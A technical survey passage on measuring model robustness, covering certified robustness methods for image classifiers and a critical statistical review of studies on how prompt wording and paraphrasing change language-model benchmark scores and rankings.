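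If the set of perturbations is small, evaluators can test all of it. A question with four answer options has only 24 possible orders, so 24 runs establish the worst case for that question if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) applies this idea to problems of increasing size. It tests every problem of each size, because a random sample could miss an isolated mistake, and defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest size up to which the model solves them all. The horizon still depends on the prompt, and for one 14-billion-parameter model it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts. The paper recommends using the lowest value in safety-critical work.

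Most sets are too large for this, so researchers search for failures instead. If they find none, how informative that result is depends on how good the search was. Research on image classifiers has shown this repeatedly since the 2010s. Researchers proposed defences against tiny, deliberately chosen changes to images and reported that known attacks failed against them. Others then broke many of these defences with stronger attacks. Beyer and colleagues argue that faulty evaluations slowed progress by hiding which defences worked, and that language models are even harder to evaluate. In their own tests, small differences between reasonable implementations of one attack changed its success rate from 71% to 85%.

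### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no perturbation in a defined set changes a classifier's prediction. For images, the set usually contains every change up to a certain size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

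Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a certified classifier out of an ordinary one. They add random noise to many copies of an image, have the ordinary classifier label each copy, and return the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

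can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ in the severity formula. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Cohen and colleagues identify the ordinary classifier that a shift of size d would affect most. Even for that classifier, the label's probability falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half while d is less than R. Random trials can therefore support a worst-case claim when a theorem connects the two. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the ordinary one inside it.

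Since p is unknown, Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample, so the zero-failure bound applies again. If all n noisy copies get the same label, p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted error rate. They used α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the limit would be about 2.5σ. These limits apply even to a classifier that always gives the same label and so has no failures at any distance.

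On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, their method correctly classified and certified 49% of images against changes up to size 0.5, but only 12% up to size 3, and it took 110 seconds per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard method still typically needs tens of thousands of noisy copies per image, and that its alternative reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten.

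Other researchers avoid sampling by limiting how fast a network's output can change. If a two-class network's output f(x) changes by at most K times the size of any change to the image, no change smaller than |f(x)|/K can reverse the prediction. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters and certified correct predictions for 41.2% of ImageNet images at size 0.14 and 22.4% at size 1. These certificates have no sampling error, but they cover fewer images at size 1 than the 37% Cohen and colleagues had certified.

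A certificate also covers only its own set of perturbations. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels and far exceed the certified size, even though a person would hardly notice. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a further difficulty with text: language models read separate tokens, so adding a little continuous noise to a word has no clear meaning. The number of changed letters also does not measure how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Replacing "now" with "not" alters one letter and can reverse an instruction. A good paraphrase may preserve the instruction even when nearly every word is different.

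## Does rewording a question change what current language models answer?

Researchers using benchmarks disagree about how much a prompt's wording affects language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and capital letters, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, varied by up to 76 points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to formatting. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that rewording a task's instructions significantly changed the ranking of models. It scored each wording on only 100 examples, so the most extreme reversals in ranking are probably partly due to chance.

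### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this sensitivity to the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, such as whether the options had letters or numbers, but kept the questions the same.

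The conventional way to score multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, so it can mark a model wrong for preferring an unexpected format. Hua and colleagues also had a second language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, which suggests that the scoring rule failed on some templates. When the second model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

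Other studies find that scoring methods affect results. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings, and its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages compared different things, such as the probabilities of full answers or of option letters. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each answer option by its best paraphrase, which narrowed score gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC.

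Some answers can be scored without a language-model judge. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

Whether a formatting failure is a scoring artefact depends on how the answer will be used. A person can understand an answer in the wrong format, but a program that expects a particular structure may fail to read it. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) therefore separately measures whether a model's sensitivity to the text around a question comes from breaking the required output format. The sensitivity ranged from almost none to large enough to dominate the average score.

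### Smaller variation and negligible variation

Hua and colleagues conclude that models' sensitivity to rewording may come mainly from how researchers score the answers, not from a weakness of the models. In their data, better scoring removes most of the variation on some benchmarks. However, they did not set an equivalence margin, which they would need to show that the remaining variation is negligible.

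On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 points among the seven models and was 1.1 points for Ministral. With 12 templates, a standard deviation of 1.1 points typically means a gap of about 3.5 points between the best and worst templates, which is more than the 2-point margin in the running example.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest standard deviation, 2.0 points, when it also served as the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Gemini's standard deviation was 0.5 points, so most of the variation probably came from the judging.

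Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded judges' instructions and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeating the same instructions gave 0.89, while rewording them gave an average of 0.40. Human annotators who worked from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Yes-or-no judges averaged between 0.26 and 0.39, depending on what they rated. Judges that compared an answer with the correct one, as Hua and colleagues' judge did, averaged 0.47. Hua and colleagues kept their judge's instructions fixed across templates, so changes in those instructions could not create differences between templates. Their choice of wording could still affect how much variation they measured.

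The choice of models also affects how stable the rankings look. The table gives the average correlation between rankings under different templates.

| Benchmark | Four open models, conventional scoring | Same four models, judge | All seven models, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The correlation of 0.90 on GPQA Diamond depends on including three commercial models. Adding models that are clearly better or worse than the rest makes any ranking look more stable. The ranking of the four open models alone changed considerably between templates.

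Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The result was the same with every template on 73% of the questions, which they take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But the other 27% had at least one right and one wrong answer, as did 48% of the questions from GPQA Diamond.

A comparison of 12 templates gives an answer many chances to change, so the churn between any two templates is lower. It follows from kappa:

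churn = (1 − kappa) × 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of right answers. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than one half, the published kappas imply an average churn of at most 9% overall and 16% on GPQA Diamond.

### Studies that reword the question

Hua and colleagues left the questions themselves unchanged. Studies that reword questions have found lower scores, but these are hard to interpret when nobody has confirmed that the new wording keeps the meaning.

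In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two models of about 7 billion parameters on roughly 300 questions from each of two science benchmarks. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a 6-point loss on 300 questions is statistically significant unless more than about 28% of the answers switched between right and wrong. If 15% switched, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from 1.7 to 10.3 points.

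Chance is therefore unlikely to explain losses of this size, but changes in the questions' meaning could. The automatic checks required each paraphrase to differ from the original and to be long enough. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that the paraphrasing model had occasionally added or omitted information.

#### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three benchmarks. They used a language model to replace words with synonyms and, separately, to rearrange sentences without changing the vocabulary. On the 15,858 questions from MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. They report significance tests for each model but no confidence intervals for the drops in accuracy.

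Synonyms also replaced words in the answer options. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the established name of Maslow's theory, so a model could know the theory and still miss the answer. Kostić and colleagues had told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but they report no human check that it did.

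Spoiled questions could account for the whole loss. Suppose the synonyms made a share s of the questions unanswerable, so that models could only guess among four options. The expected loss would be

loss = s × (original accuracy − 25%)

For the 21 models that originally scored above 30%, the published losses correspond to values of s between 15% and 24%. This explanation would also account for why larger models lose more on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues interpret as lower robustness. If some questions become unanswerable, a model that originally answered more questions correctly will tend to lose more points. The scores cannot show whether this happened, but reading a random sample of the altered questions could.

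#### A check that could not fail

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on almost 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored higher with the original wording than with typical random mixes of the original and its paraphrases. MMLU has so many questions that these mixes all give nearly the same score, so a loss of a few tenths of a point would be enough to put a model among the 28.

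Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases preserved the questions' meaning because models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew. But the number of distinct answers can't fall as paraphrases are added, whatever the paraphrases mean. Average accuracy was the same, 54%, on the first and fifth paraphrases, but this would also happen if both sets contained equally many questions whose meaning had changed. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases need manual checks.

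The scoring method, which took the single most probable next token as the answer, may also have failed for some models. Six models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, as if they had always chosen the same option. One of the six was the base version of Mistral Nemo, whose instruction-trained version averaged 63%.

By contrast, Romanou and colleagues, whose checks included review by three human experts, found that paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points. This suggests that careful checking reduces the measured drop, although their study also used newer models and different questions.

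### Average scores and answers under every wording

Studies can also disagree because they measure different things. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of four OpenAI models on TruthfulQA by 0.8 to 2.6 points. It also counted how often a model answered a question from another benchmark, SimpleQA, correctly under every paraphrase. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used the same strict measure in *The Wording Effect*, testing eight open models with about 20 rewordings per problem.

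| Model | Benchmark | Right with the original wording | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | SimpleQA | 15.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 94.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU | 81.2% | 23.4% |
| Phi-4 | GSM8K | 93.4% | 38.2% |

A model's score can fall sharply on the strict measure while its average accuracy falls only slightly. If each of 20 rewordings independently made 4.5% of the right answers wrong, only about 40% would stay right under all 20. GPT-OSS-20B kept about that share of its right answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Real failures probably cluster on certain problems, in which case the average loss per rewording would be higher than 4.5%.

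Thakur and colleagues defined rewording broadly, to include addressing the model as an artist or farmer, turning one question into several, removing content and adding ambiguity. A language model discarded versions that it classified as having a different answer, but nobody compared its decisions with human judgement. When the team used other models to write, check and score the versions, the share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong on at least one version fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. The ranking of models by fragility hardly changed.

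They also asked each version only once, at temperature zero. Rane found that some answers change at that setting even when the prompt stays the same, so a fair baseline would repeat the original question as many times as there are rewordings. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses repeated answers to an unchanged prompt as a baseline. It also uses paraphrases as a kind of placebo when testing whether another edit, such as a change to a patient's details, matters. If an edit changes answers no more than a paraphrase that alters the text to a similar extent, there is little evidence that the edit's content matters.

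### A routine robustness check

Papers about other topics often include a paraphrase test as a supporting check. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models protect a person or animal at little risk before saving an object that is about to be damaged. In one question, a dog is standing in shallow water when an e-book reader falls in. The paper's benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 such questions based on 34 scenarios. Models often dealt with the person or animal first, while four human raters never did.

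To check that this did not depend on the wording, Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every question. Two other models checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording. Four of the nine models then answered each of the 262 remaining questions four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal. The minimum detectable effects are approximate and come from the widths of the intervals.

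| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change (points) | 95% interval (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 | 6.7 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 | 23 |

Li and colleagues report "no statistically reliable shift". Every interval includes zero, but the data are consistent with a fall of 22.3 points for Jev. Even the most precise result, for DeepSeek, is consistent with a fall of 6.3 points, more than 40% of its original rate. A second measure is the share of questions on which at least one of the four answers favours the person or animal. Its intervals also include zero, and the widest runs from −19.9 to +12.9 points.

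The intervals are wide because the 262 questions come from only 34 scenarios, and Li and colleagues correctly resampled whole scenarios. Adding more questions to the same scenarios would do little to narrow them. With the 10-point margin that Choi and colleagues used for language effects, the choice rates of the three chat models would pass an equivalence test, but Jev's would not. Li and colleagues set no margin. They could also have reported an exclusion bound for each model, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does for its null results. For the choice rates, these bounds would be about 5.8 points for DeepSeek, 7.9 for GLM, 4.9 for Kimi and 20 for Jev.

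The check on meaning was comparatively strong. Li and colleagues also read 50 of the paraphrases and found none that changed the meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the paraphrases changed the meaning. The labelling was weaker, because different models labelled the answers to the original and paraphrased questions, and a difference in labelling could have hidden or created a small shift. This does not affect the results for Jev, whose choices needed no labelling.

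The test supports the paper's main finding, although it does not establish invariance. Even at the lower ends of the intervals, the three chat models would choose the person or animal in about 8% to 13% of answers, and Jev in 56%. The behaviour therefore does not depend on one wording. The data do not support a ranking of the three chat models, whose original rates are within 3 points of one another. Li and colleagues limit the result to the kind of rewrites they tested.

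### Narrower claims that the evidence supports

The table compares the main studies against the requirements for a claim of invariance. None of the studies sets a margin for changes in the score or reports a minimum detectable effect.

| Study | What changed | Results for each model | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Prompt template | Yes | People marked the answers, not the templates |
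| Navarro Carranza | Question | Yes | Automatic checks of length and difference |
| Kostić and colleagues | Question and answer options | Yes | Instructions to the rewriting model |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Question | Yes | Indirect, from the models' answers |
| Thakur and colleagues | Question, context and structure | Yes | One language model |
| Li and colleagues (ProtectionBench) | Question | Yes | Two language models, and authors read 50 |

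Some limited claims still hold, including one about sentence structure on MMLU. The largest loss Kostić and colleagues found there for any model was 2.4 points. Even if rearranging the sentences changed 20% of the results, the 90% interval for that loss would end just below 3 points, so all 23 models would pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. Only six would pass with a 2-point margin, and two of those scored no better than guessing on the original questions. This calculation treats the questions as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

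There is also good evidence that rewording barely changes the ranking of a wide range of models on MMLU. Kostić and colleagues called two rankings strictly equivalent if their Kendall's tau correlation was above 0.9. The lower ends of their confidence intervals were 0.93 for synonyms and 0.97 for rearranged sentences. Lunardi and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But their models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs of models scored too far apart to change places. A high correlation across such a range does not show that rewording preserves the order of models with similar scores.

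On the other two benchmarks, Kostić and colleagues could not show strict equivalence and concluded that leaderboards are brittle. They treated a failure to show equivalence as evidence of a difference, the reverse of the usual mistake. For example, replacing words with synonyms on a reading benchmark gave a correlation of 0.93, above the threshold, but the interval extended below it, to 0.83. The result is therefore inconclusive about whether the ranking is stable.

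There is evidence that rewording a question changes some individual answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope images of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Evidence on open-ended tasks is more limited. *AlienBench* (November 2026) tests originality by asking models to imagine a creature on another planet. It compares the models' results under the original wording with their results under each of five alternatives written by hand. Agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A researcher who had tried only the wording with 0.97 agreement could have concluded that the benchmark was insensitive to rewording.
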